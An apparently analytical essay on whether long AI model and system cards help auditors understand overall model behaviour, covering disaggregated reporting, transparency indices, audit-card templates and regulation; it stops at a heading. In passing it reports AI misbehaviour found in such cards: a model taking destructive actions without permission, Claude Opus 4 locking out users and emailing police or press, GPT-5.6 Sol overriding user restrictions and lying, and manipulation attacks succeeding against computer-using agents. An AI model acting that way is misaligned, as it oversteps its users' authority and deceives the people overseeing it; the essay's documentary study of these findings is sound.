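# Whether Detailed Model Documentation Lets Auditors Grasp an AI System's Overall Behaviour

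## Model cards, system cards and what it means to grasp overall behaviour

Companies that build AI models usually publish a document with each one that describes its purpose, test results and known weaknesses. The shorter kind is called a model card. The longer kind, a system card, covers the model as customers will use it, including its filters and monitoring, along with the safety tests and the company's reasons for release. Sometimes people outside the team that built the system also assess it and write an audit report.

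An auditor, in the broad sense, is anyone who must judge a system from its documentation, whatever their job title. Auditors want to know the system's overall behaviour, which is how it tends to act across the situations it will meet, including ones that nobody tested. Model cards and system cards report results from particular tests, and people in the field disagree about whether a reader can infer overall behaviour from those results. The question has become more pressing as the documents have grown from a page or two to more than three hundred pages.

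### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wrote that trained models were already used in medicine, hiring and policing with very little documentation, so faults became known only after they had harmed people. One of their examples is Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

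Their remedy was a record of one to two pages with nine sections:

1. Model details: who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the main uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments that may change how well the model works.
4. Metrics: the numbers that sum up performance, why the developers chose them, and any decision thresholds.
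5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results and the reasons for picking them.
6. Training data: the same information where the developer can give it, and a minimum where it cannot.
7. Quantitative analyses: the results, for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Most of the argument for the format rests on the seventh section. Mitchell and colleagues wanted disaggregated reporting, meaning separate results for each group or condition, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a face detector misses 20% of the faces of darker-skinned women but 2% of faces in every other group, and these women appear in 5% of the test photographs. The overall miss rate is 2.9%, which would not suggest a problem. Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would also dilute the failure, so the format asks for results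 for combinations of factors.

The two sample cards in the paper describe a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Each does one job, so nine short sections can plausibly cover most of what it will do. The template fits a language model that writes code, answers medical questions and operates a computer much less well. The format also had a gap from the start, because Mitchell and colleagues allowed companies to keep proprietary training methods private and conceded that training data might be impossible to describe in practice.

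The intended readers have also changed. The 2018 proposal included people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Google's current account of the practice, *Model Cards*, describes cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though Google adds that regulators and end users can still learn from them.

### The system card

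The argument for having system cards as well as model cards is that the system around a model changes what the model does. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising this idea as "System-Level Transparency", on the grounds that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but different filters. A card for the weights alone would therefore not describe either product properly. Fable 5, which anyone can use, has extra filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other topics. When the cybersecurity filter triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted.

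That document opens with a two-page executive summary, then covers Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, and safety when the model uses tools. The alignment assessment, which asks whether the model acts as its developers intend, takes up 119 pages. Chapters on the model's possible welfare and its capabilities follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) begins with the six things the company most wants readers to know and spends more than half its length on OpenAI's framework for severe risks. Under that framework, OpenAI assigns named risk levels once evidence crosses a threshold. It rates the GPT-5.6 models "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and judges that they fall short of "Critical", the top level, in cybersecurity.

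The developer writes the system card and does most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded Fable 5 in September, states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that outside evaluators' input informed its risk judgements and its decision to launch. A card also does not bind anyone. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that such documents describe how developers trained and tested a system but do not specify the rules it must follow in use.

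### The audit report

In an early example for a large language model, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release in October 2024. They published a short overview of their findings in each area tested and a separate, detailed technical report.

Much outside testing reaches the public through the developer's own card. The Fable 5 card has sections on work by UK AISI, by METR, which studies how much AI systems can do on their own, and by the testing company Andon Labs. The GPT-5.6 card has sections on UK AISI and on Apollo Research, another evaluation group. These sections are useful, but they are not quite audit reports, because the developer makes the final decision about what its card includes. A card can also report outside findings inaccurately. Anthropic's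 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included findings on model welfare from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and Anthropic had to correct them a day after publication to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

### How long the documents are

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cards have page numbers, so their length is easy to check. In *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (Workroom Productions, 2026), software tester James Lyndsay counts six pages of assessment in an older document, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (June 2024).

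| Document | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The original proposal, Mitchell and colleagues | October 2018 | 1–2 pages |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum, Anthropic | June 2024 | about 6 pages of assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | April 2026 | 245 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic | June 2026 | 317 pages |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI | July 2026 | 80 pages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | September 2026 | at least 210 pages |

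The jump in length between 2024 and 2026 is real, but the table exaggerates it because Anthropic regarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an evolution of the Claude 3 family and so wrote a supplement to an existing card. Growth has also been uneven. The Fable 5.1 contents list ends at page 210, roughly a hundred pages earlier than the list in its predecessor's card, published three months before. OpenAI's card for a flagship family is a quarter the length of the Fable 5 card. Length seems to depend at least as much on a company's habits as on what its model can do.

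Word counts, unlike page counts, don't depend on layout. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards for the newsletter Free Systems. They report a total of roughly 476,000 words and an average of about 30,700 for the system cards. These figures are consistent if the average excludes the shorter model cards, since 22 documents of 30,700 words would total about 675,000. The reported total allows for at most 15 system cards of average length. With 15, the other seven documents would average some 2,200 words each, which is plausible for a short model card. Campsie and colleagues don't give the split, so this is only a consistency check. At 250 words a minute, an average system card takes about two hours to read and the whole collection about 32.

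### Who the auditors are

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups who might read a model card, including software developers, policymakers, organisations considering adopting a model, and people affected by its decisions, but they didn't name auditors. Four kinds of auditor matter for judging current systems, and they differ in how much they can see besides the documents.

Internal reviewers can see nearly everything, and they decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which safeguards. For them, the system card is mostly a record of a decision they have already made. Before Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment. Later tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to a few partners for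 defensive work.

Outside assessors whom a developer engages get access to the model, often before release, and usually check a narrower question, whether the company's claim about one particular risk holds up. METR's tests of Mythos 5, for example, addressed whether the model could automate AI research. According to Anthropic, the results were consistent with its view that the model remains well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers. The tests are a useful check on that conclusion, but they don't cover most of the system card's other chapters.

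A regulator has to decide whether a company has met its legal duties and whether to demand changes, so omissions matter more to it than to a casual reader. Anthropic names two of the regimes it must answer to: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. UK AISI is a government body, but in the cards it acts as a tester.

Independent analysts, who decide what to tell the public or which of two models to recommend, have the least information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes very long readings of these documents, reviewed the GPT-5.6 card before the model's general release and called it "the best hint" then available about the model. In *GPT-5.6*, he concludes from the card that the new model is a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Mythos. A hospital or school choosing a product is in much the same position,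 usually with less time and expertise.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) includes the complaint that some system cards are "not understandable to external auditors". Checking such a claim requires first deciding what would count as understanding.

### Four tests of understanding

Somebody could recite every score in a model's card and still have no idea how the model would behave in a particular office. Four abilities come closer than recall to what auditors need, and an experimenter could test a reader on each of them.

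One way to show a grasp of a model's overall behaviour is to predict what it would do in a situation that no documented test covered. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. An auditor who has grasped the model could estimate how often it would delete folders without permission when asked to tidy a company's files. Someone else could then check the estimate by running the case many times.

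Another is comparing two models correctly, which is hard because the scores are easy to misread. On OpenAI's test for gory content, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, stayed within policy in 70.8% of cases, against 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the score doesn't mean that Sol breaks the rule in three of every ten conversations about violence. OpenAI also warns against comparing the scores with figures outside the same table, since its test data and grading change over time. Fable 5's filters hand cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, so a buyer comparing Fable 5 with a rival on that work should assume performance close to Opus 4.8's, well below the headline scores for Mythos 5.

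A reader should also notice omissions and contradictions. In the 9 June 2026 edition of the Fable 5 card, the executive summary gave the risk from misalignment as "low", while the relevant chapter gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. An experimenter could give auditors the uncorrected edition and count how many caught the mismatch. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page marks them. Training data was one of the nine original headings, yet Anthropic covers its training data and process in a few paragraphs on one of the card's 317 pages, and names no individual dataset. Comparing different companies' cards can reveal such gaps. Mowshowitz remarks that many things he finds in Anthropic's cards are missing from OpenAI's.

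The last ability is reaching a sound decision, which depends on who is deciding. A regulator and a hospital buyer may read the same page and rightly act differently because they have different things at stake. A sound decision may also differ from the developer's. An experimenter could compare a reader's decision with the judgement of experts who had more time and used the system directly, or with what happened afterwards, although a careless decision sometimes turns out well by luck.

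A reader may do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone who ranks two models correctly might still mispredict how both will behave in an unfamiliar setting, so an experiment that tests only comparison provides little evidence about prediction.

Proposals for getting auditors to this kind of understanding fall into four positions:

- Developers should publish everything they can, because any summary throws away something that some auditor will need.
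- Somebody should combine the many metrics into one aggregate score, so that people without the time or training to read a long card can still compare systems.
- Documents should be short but stop before a single number, using a profile of separate scores, a named risk level or a brief overview that leads down to the data, as in the trading cards that Campsie and colleagues made from the documents they collected.
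- Documents are not enough in any format, and auditors need direct access to the system together with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

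## The case for full detail

People who want developers to publish everything extend the argument for disaggregated reporting, which is that readers can't recover individual results from an average.

### What an average hides

Suppose an AI medical assistant correctly answers 99% of questions about adults, which make up 90% of a test, and 59% of questions about children, which make up the other 10%. Its overall success rate is (0.90 × 0.99) + (0.10 × 0.59), or 95%. The developer could truthfully report that figure, and it would be accurate enough for a clinic that mostly sees adults. But a children's hospital relying on it would expect one wrong answer in 20 and get about eight.

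A high overall success rate is compatible with a much lower rate for some groups of cases. If 5% of all cases fail, and every failure falls within a group that makes up 10% of cases, the success rate for that group is 50%. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, it could be zero.

Separate rates let readers calculate the success rate for their own mix of cases, by multiplying the rate for each kind of case by its share of the total and adding the results. A clinic where half the patients are children would get 79%. Separate rates can also reverse a ranking. A rival assistant that succeeds on 94% of questions of each kind has a slightly worse average but is a far better choice for the children's hospital.

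The argument has a practical limit, because somebody has to choose the groups. Ten factors with four values each produce more than a million combinations, far too many for a test set to cover. A rate of 59% measured on 100 cases has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and on ten cases the margin is about 30. Publishing every test question and its result would let the hospital sort the cases itself. But developers may train later models on the published questions, which would spoil the test, and some test material is too sensitive to publish.

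### A classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so few outsiders could test the tool. OpenAI trained and evaluated it on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and published a model card with the results.

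The headline results were good. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's finding that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while catching about as many abusive images as the company's existing system. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This nearly restates the first result, since finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flagged images makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* adds that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts in a test on images from live services.

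The card also gives results by estimated age, race and sex, which reveal differences that the headline figures don't show. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, it would miss about 387 in the first and 97 to 155 in the others.

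A platform that knows about this gap can respond to it. The classifier gives each image a score, and the platform chooses how high the score must be before a person looks at the image. A lower threshold catches more abuse but produces more false alarms. The safety team could lower the threshold so that reviewers see more borderline images, or run a second tool alongside the classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that performance figures should guide these choices. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argued before the release that a team can't build an adequate safety net around a system whose gaps it doesn't understand.

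The gap matters only if the test images resemble real ones, and US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. Makers of competing classifiers don't publish cards, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's tool is worse than theirs. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, co-wrote the article. It was also written about a week after the release, too early to know what platforms would do with the figures. The classifier does a single job, like the two systems in the 2018 sample cards. The case is strong evidence for disaggregated reporting but weak evidence for long documents, because only a handful of numbers mattered.

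### Claims that outsiders can check

Specific statements are more useful to an auditor than vague ones because they can turn out to be wrong. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on how much they disclose, used to give a point for very general descriptions of what a model can do. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) concede that some of these descriptions were useless. Their example, that a language model is capable of "text generation", is too vague for any test to contradict.

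Readers also need specific statements to see whether a company later becomes less open. In 2024 the index quoted OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which said that reviewers and automated systems looked for violations of the company's usage rules and that repeat offenders got warnings, suspensions or bans. For a later model, o3, Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement, mainly a remark that the model can refuse to use its image generator. AI21 Labs stated in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but gave no figure in 2025.

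Outsiders can best check a company's test result by rerunning the test, which requires the prompts and the code. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only AI21 Labs and IBM published both for their tests of capability, only IBM did so for tests of risk, and none did so for tests of safeguards. None adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a high score reflected ability or memorized answers. Much of what companies publish is therefore specific but too incomplete to verify.

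### A few readers on behalf of many

Very few people will read a 300-page model card, but supporters of full detail argue that a few readers are enough if they pass on what they find.

Their best example began with Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025. It described tests in which Claude Opus 4 had access to a command line, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user and had instructions to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking the user out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Theo Browne, a software developer and YouTuber, read about this and wondered whether other companies' models would do the same.

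Browne built SnitchBench to find out. The benchmark gives a model an email tool and the internal records of a fictional drug company that is concealing harm in a clinical trial. Browne varied the model's tools and how boldly the instructions told it to act, then counted how often it contacted the authorities or the press. The programmer Simon Willison reran parts of the test with his own software and published the results. Some models from other developers also reported the company. One passage in Anthropic's card had led to a comparison that none of the developers had published.

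The passage was useful because it described the tools, the instructions and the kind of wrongdoing involved. A summary such as "the model sometimes acts without permission" would have been accurate but would have given Browne little to build on. However, he was also drawn to the result because it was startling, and a more important result in a dull table might not have attracted such a reader.

Expert readers can also turn a card into advice. In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Sol is too willing to override its users' restrictions and has a problem with lying, and he considers both serious enough to matter in everyday use. Someone deciding whether to let Sol edit company files can act on these warnings without reading the card. They have to trust Mowshowitz, but a second expert can check his reading because the card is public.

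The outside experts still depend on what the developer tested. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that he was not at all confident the tests in that model's card would reveal new alignment problems or dangerous abilities. He relied instead on a general impression, including how people were reacting to the model. He would like every company to run every test that any company runs, which would make the results more complete and comparable.

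AI systems may make long documents easier to search. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Claude 4 and had it look for information about six companies alongside their own staff. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant material that the staff had missed on 13 of the index's 100 questions, and missed material that the staff had found on eight. It did worse on training data and computing, where answers usually required close reading of a few documents. It also returned irrelevant material that took expertise to recognise. The staff's omissions show how easily specialists can overlook information that a company has already made public.

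### What makes a result interpretable

More numbers don't help much if readers can't tell how the assessors got them. Suppose an assessor reports that a model completed three of 40 hacking tasks. That result is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do if the assessor had two days and the model's safeguards blocked most requests, but much stronger evidence if the assessor had two months and a version without safeguards.

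Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to report this kind of context, either as a separate document or within an existing card. They ask for six things:

- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record.
- What they evaluated: the model alone or with added tools, what it can do or what it tends to do, and what change would make the findings out of date.
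- How they evaluated it, and why the tests are a reasonable stand-in for the ability or risk in question.
- Their access and resources, such as whether safeguards were on and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- The integrity of the process, meaning who chose the auditors, who paid them and on what terms.
- Review and communication: who checked the work, how readers can request corrections, and whether there are clear definitions and a summary for non-specialists.

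Auditors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings. Staufer and colleagues arrived at this list by scoring 25 papers on AI evaluation and related subjects by how strongly each recommended reporting each item. They then refined the template by interviewing ten experts from companies, non-profits and government.

They used the template to score 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each item zero for no information, one for minimal information and two for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for acknowledging the limits of the findings (1.30), followed by describing what the auditors had evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15). They were lowest for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only seven of the 20 reports described the auditors' access or resources. Only three covered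 selection or conflicts of interest, and those tended to discuss the people hired to provide a human baseline rather than the auditors. None stated when its findings would expire. Scores also varied within companies, and the averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

These scores measure how fully a report describes an audit, not how good the audit was. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. The sample also predates the very long cards of 2026, which may score better. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the template takes time that small auditors may not have, and that readers would still struggle to verify the answers. Their interviews also suggest that fuller reports may do less to inform government than some hope. Policymakers used evaluation reports less than auditors did, because they had little time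 and tended to read them at a high level.

### Omission and length

Most of the six items would take a sentence or a paragraph to report, which supports the view that the main fault of current documents is what they leave out. Cutting a card from 300 pages to 30 wouldn't show whether the auditors had two days or two months. *AI Transparency Atlas* says outside auditors can't understand some system cards, and on this view the remedy is to add the missing context.

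OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers, launched in August 2026, is an example. The company applies extra protections when a user reports being under 18 or when its software estimates that they are. A RAND researcher wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is safer for teens* (2026) that OpenAI had published evaluations on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but not the share of actual teenagers that its software identifies. Parents need that figure to tell how many teenagers who don't give their real age will get the protections, and it would help them more than further detail on how well the protections work.

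Companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four published results of risk tests when they released their models, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while risk results may lead to lawsuits. The pattern extends well beyond the largest companies. In a study of 32,111 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, limitations and evaluation were among the sections that developers most often left empty.

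Companies have reasons for withholding some details. Google told the index that figures for computing power, combined with information about a model's design and training data, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Some of this is surely convenient for Google, but the concern isn't absurd, so a rule to publish everything has to allow exceptions. Staufer and colleagues suggest making redactions visible, so that readers at least know something is missing.

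Documentation can also be both too long and incomplete. A missing figure is easier to spot in a two-page card with nine fixed headings than in a 300-page report whose structure varies by company.

### How the transparency index keeps score

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company oversees that use. Each question is worth one point, so a company scores as much for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

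Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the index's staff wrote reports for the other six from public information. Two staff members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the project's website). Most of the drop comes from changes in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming less open. Nine companies were scored in both years, and Wan and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the change for eight of them. Those eight fell by an average of 5.75 points, about a third of the overall drop. The ninth, AI21 Labs, also declined slightly. Newcomers lowered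 the average much more, as xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29.

Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and 36 were adapted from old ones, often with a stricter standard. The way of collecting answers also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports written by the index's staff scored about half as much on average as those written by companies. This probably explains part of Mistral's 37-point fall, the largest of any company. Mistral's switch from a flagship model that anyone could download to one that it kept private probably explains another part.

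These figures can't show how much of the decline the new questions caused. The nine unchanged questions would allow a fair comparison, but Wan and colleagues use them only for examples and don't calculate an average. The individual examples are convincing. OpenAI, for instance, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. We can reasonably conclude that several important companies have become less open, but not that the whole industry has become less open by 17 points.

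### What the law requires

Two legal regimes now require developers to write much of this information down, but they differ in who can see it. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, binds developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

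| What the developer must document | Source of the duty | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design, size, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use | EU code | Regulators on request; companies that build on the model see part of it |
| A summary of the training data | EU AI Act | The public |
| For the most capable models, how the developer assessed and reduced severe risks, and why it went ahead | EU code | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks |
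| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | SB 53, larger developers | The public, with redactions |
| A report on each new model, with its intended uses and restrictions; larger developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | SB 53 | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | SB 53, larger developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

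The European system therefore mainly informs regulators. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure and that the code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, is also one of the code's authors.) They expect the public summaries of training data to make the most difference, since companies have been secretive about data in every edition of the index. California's law gives the public more, but mostly in summary. Companies that publish a 300-page card are going well beyond what either law requires.

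SB 53 also strengthens the argument that outsiders can hold a company to its claims. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A cautious lawyer might respond by making a company's statements vaguer, which is a good reason for the law to specify what a report must contain. Most official guidance doesn't go that far. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only two called for reports to describe auditors' access and resources. One was the EU's regime, in which they included a draft of the code.

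### Disclosure and understanding

A company can answer every question in the index without helping anyone understand its model. IBM, which got a near-perfect score, reported its risk tests by listing scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm, including violence, deception and leaks of personal information. IBM got one point for this list, the same as another company could get for a long account of how and when its model misbehaves. The scores would barely help an auditor predict what IBM's model would do in an unfamiliar situation. On some questions, companies can even get points by saying they don't have the information and naming the supplier that does.

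Wan and colleagues have tried to make points harder to earn. A company must now publish its code and prompts to claim that outsiders can reproduce a test, and a vague description of a model's abilities no longer counts. These changes bring the score closer to measuring whether a capable outsider could learn something, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone has. The *Audit Cards* template has the same limitation, since it assumes that readers who know an auditor's access and funding will judge the results better.

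Supporters of full detail can fairly answer that disclosure comes first, because readers cannot learn from a figure that a company never published. The children's hospital, for example, needs the 59% figure before it can use it sensibly. But this shows only that detail is necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, someone would have to give some auditors the full record and others a shorter one, then compare how well the two groups predicted the system's behaviour.

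## The case that long documents hide the whole

Critics of very long cards agree that an average can hide a failure. They add that several hundred separate results can also hide a system's overall behaviour, because a reader may have every figure without knowing which ones matter or why the developer drew its conclusion.

The argument predates system cards. In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) described ten limits on transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. One is that an organisation can release so much information, by accident or on purpose, that the important parts are hard to find. Another is that looking inside a complex system isn't enough to understand it, and that understanding usually requires some interaction with it.

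Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2014) were harsher in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a book about laws that require businesses to give people information before they borrow money, agree to medical treatment or accept an online contract. They argue that most people don't read these disclosures, and that those who do seldom understand them or use them well. They attribute this partly to overload, when a single disclosure is too long or complex, and partly to accumulation, when each disclosure competes with all the others a person receives.

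Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about ordinary people making occasional choices, whereas many auditors have technical training and read such documents for a living. A regulator with enough staff can cope with one 300-page card, but it is harder to keep up when developers keep publishing new ones.

### Running out of attention

Five of the cards Anthropic published between April and September 2026 total at least 1,200 pages. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz remarks that he had another 244 pages to read only six weeks after the previous model, and decides to focus on what had changed. This saves time, but it works only for readers who remember the earlier cards, and they could still miss a slow drift over several releases.

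The meaning of a conclusion can also change while its wording stays the same. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic checks whether each model crosses a threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help people make and use such weapons. Anthropic revised the threshold before the Opus 4.8 card, and a model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new threshold is harder to reach, so an auditor learns less from the statement that a model falls short of it.

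In the card, Anthropic called the change a clarification, though it had called it a revision in the policy itself. Mowshowitz and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, both noted this. Someone who went straight to the results would have had no reason to look for a new definition, though supporters of full detail could fairly say that two attentive readers were enough.

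People who read a lot of system cards don't necessarily want shorter ones. After reading the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's shorter card for GPT-5.5 "stingy". Part of his difficulty with Anthropic's cards is how often they come out, so a page limit would ease the difficulty but not remove it.

### Results that don't line up

A reader can compare two systems from their cards only if both cards report results from the same tests under the same conditions. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang reviewed the documents for five leading models in *AI Transparency Atlas* and found that each developer emphasised different subjects. xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. Meta gave more space to environmental footprint and community governance, while Anthropic covered topics including model welfare and studies of the model's inner workings.

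Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and counted 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. The exact counts depend on which headings their software grouped as similar.

Differences in headings, such as "How to use" in place of "Usage", mainly inconvenience people who want to compare dozens of cards or search them automatically. They won't confuse someone reading a single card. They are also evidence of inconsistency rather than excessive length, since the sample came from a site where anyone can post a model with a card of any size.

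Only one of the figures that Mamirov and colleagues quote supports their claim that several important categories appeared in fewer than half of the 100 cards. Interpretability appeared in about 20% of cards, but safety evaluation appeared in roughly 65% and bias in roughly 60%, although often superficially.

Cards can be hard to compare even when they come from one company and report the same measure. Anthropic combines many capability tests into an index and recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds models. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in its July card but 160.73 in the September card, where Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98. A reader who compared the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would get their order wrong. The differences are well within the margins of error, and Anthropic warns that the values will shift.

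Differences in test conditions also make scores hard to compare between companies. For ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic raised the time limit for each attempt from five hours to 12 because models at high effort settings would otherwise run out of time before using all their permitted steps. That seems sensible, but if another developer kept the original limit, its score would have the same name but reflect a harder task.

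### How much each result should count

Even if two cards reported the same tests under the same conditions, a reader would still have to decide which results mattered most, and the tables may not make clear how the developer weighted them.

In its biology assessment of Opus 5, for example, Anthropic ran five automated tests and concluded that Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better. Yet it judged Mythos 5 the more capable model for developing novel weapons. The deciding evidence came from a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to a particular muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, and spent much of its effort checking its own work.

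The evidence from project planning may well be the better evidence, since planning a long project is closer to real research than answering virology questions. But it consists of three runs, only one of them by Mythos 5, and nobody could have reached Anthropic's conclusion by combining the five automated results. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz asks why Fable 5 needs strict biology filters if Opus 5 can do without them.

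A long card can also make a serious result look minor. The LessWrong review highlights a test in which an attacker repeatedly tries to manipulate a model while it operates a computer. With up to 200 attempts, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 57% of the time even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. The same card reported improvements on most measures of alignment, and the reviewer thinks Anthropic gave the fourfold increase too little attention.

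A firm planning to let the model handle invoices on office computers might reasonably treat that figure as the most important number in the document, while a firm that wants summaries of its own reports could ignore it. A developer can't weight the results to suit both firms, but it can state which results would have changed its own decision, which would help readers more than another table.

### False alarms

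More tests also mean more results that look bad by chance. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests on a model with nothing wrong with it, and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and the average number is five.

Real models do have faults, which makes the alarms harder to interpret. If two of the 100 tests cover behaviours that have got worse, and each test detects a real change 80% of the time, a reader can expect 1.6 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about one alarm in four would be real.

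The developer could set a stricter standard, such as a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per test. That would cut the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the tests would also miss more real problems. Repeating the flagged tests on fresh cases works better. In this example, a second round would leave an average of 1.28 true alarms and about 0.25 false ones, so roughly five in six would be real. The developer can easily repeat the tests, but someone who has only the document can't.

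The tests in a card aren't independent either, since one AI model may score dozens of them. If that model is too harsh, many results can look worse at once. Sharing a grader doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together, and a reader may mistake a group of them for a consistent pattern in the system's behaviour.

Margins of error help readers interpret a single comparison. For example, Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but within the margin of error. A reader who scans 100 such comparisons for the worst one also needs to account for the number scanned, because a large gap is more likely to appear by chance among many comparisons than in one.

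### From "very low" to "low"

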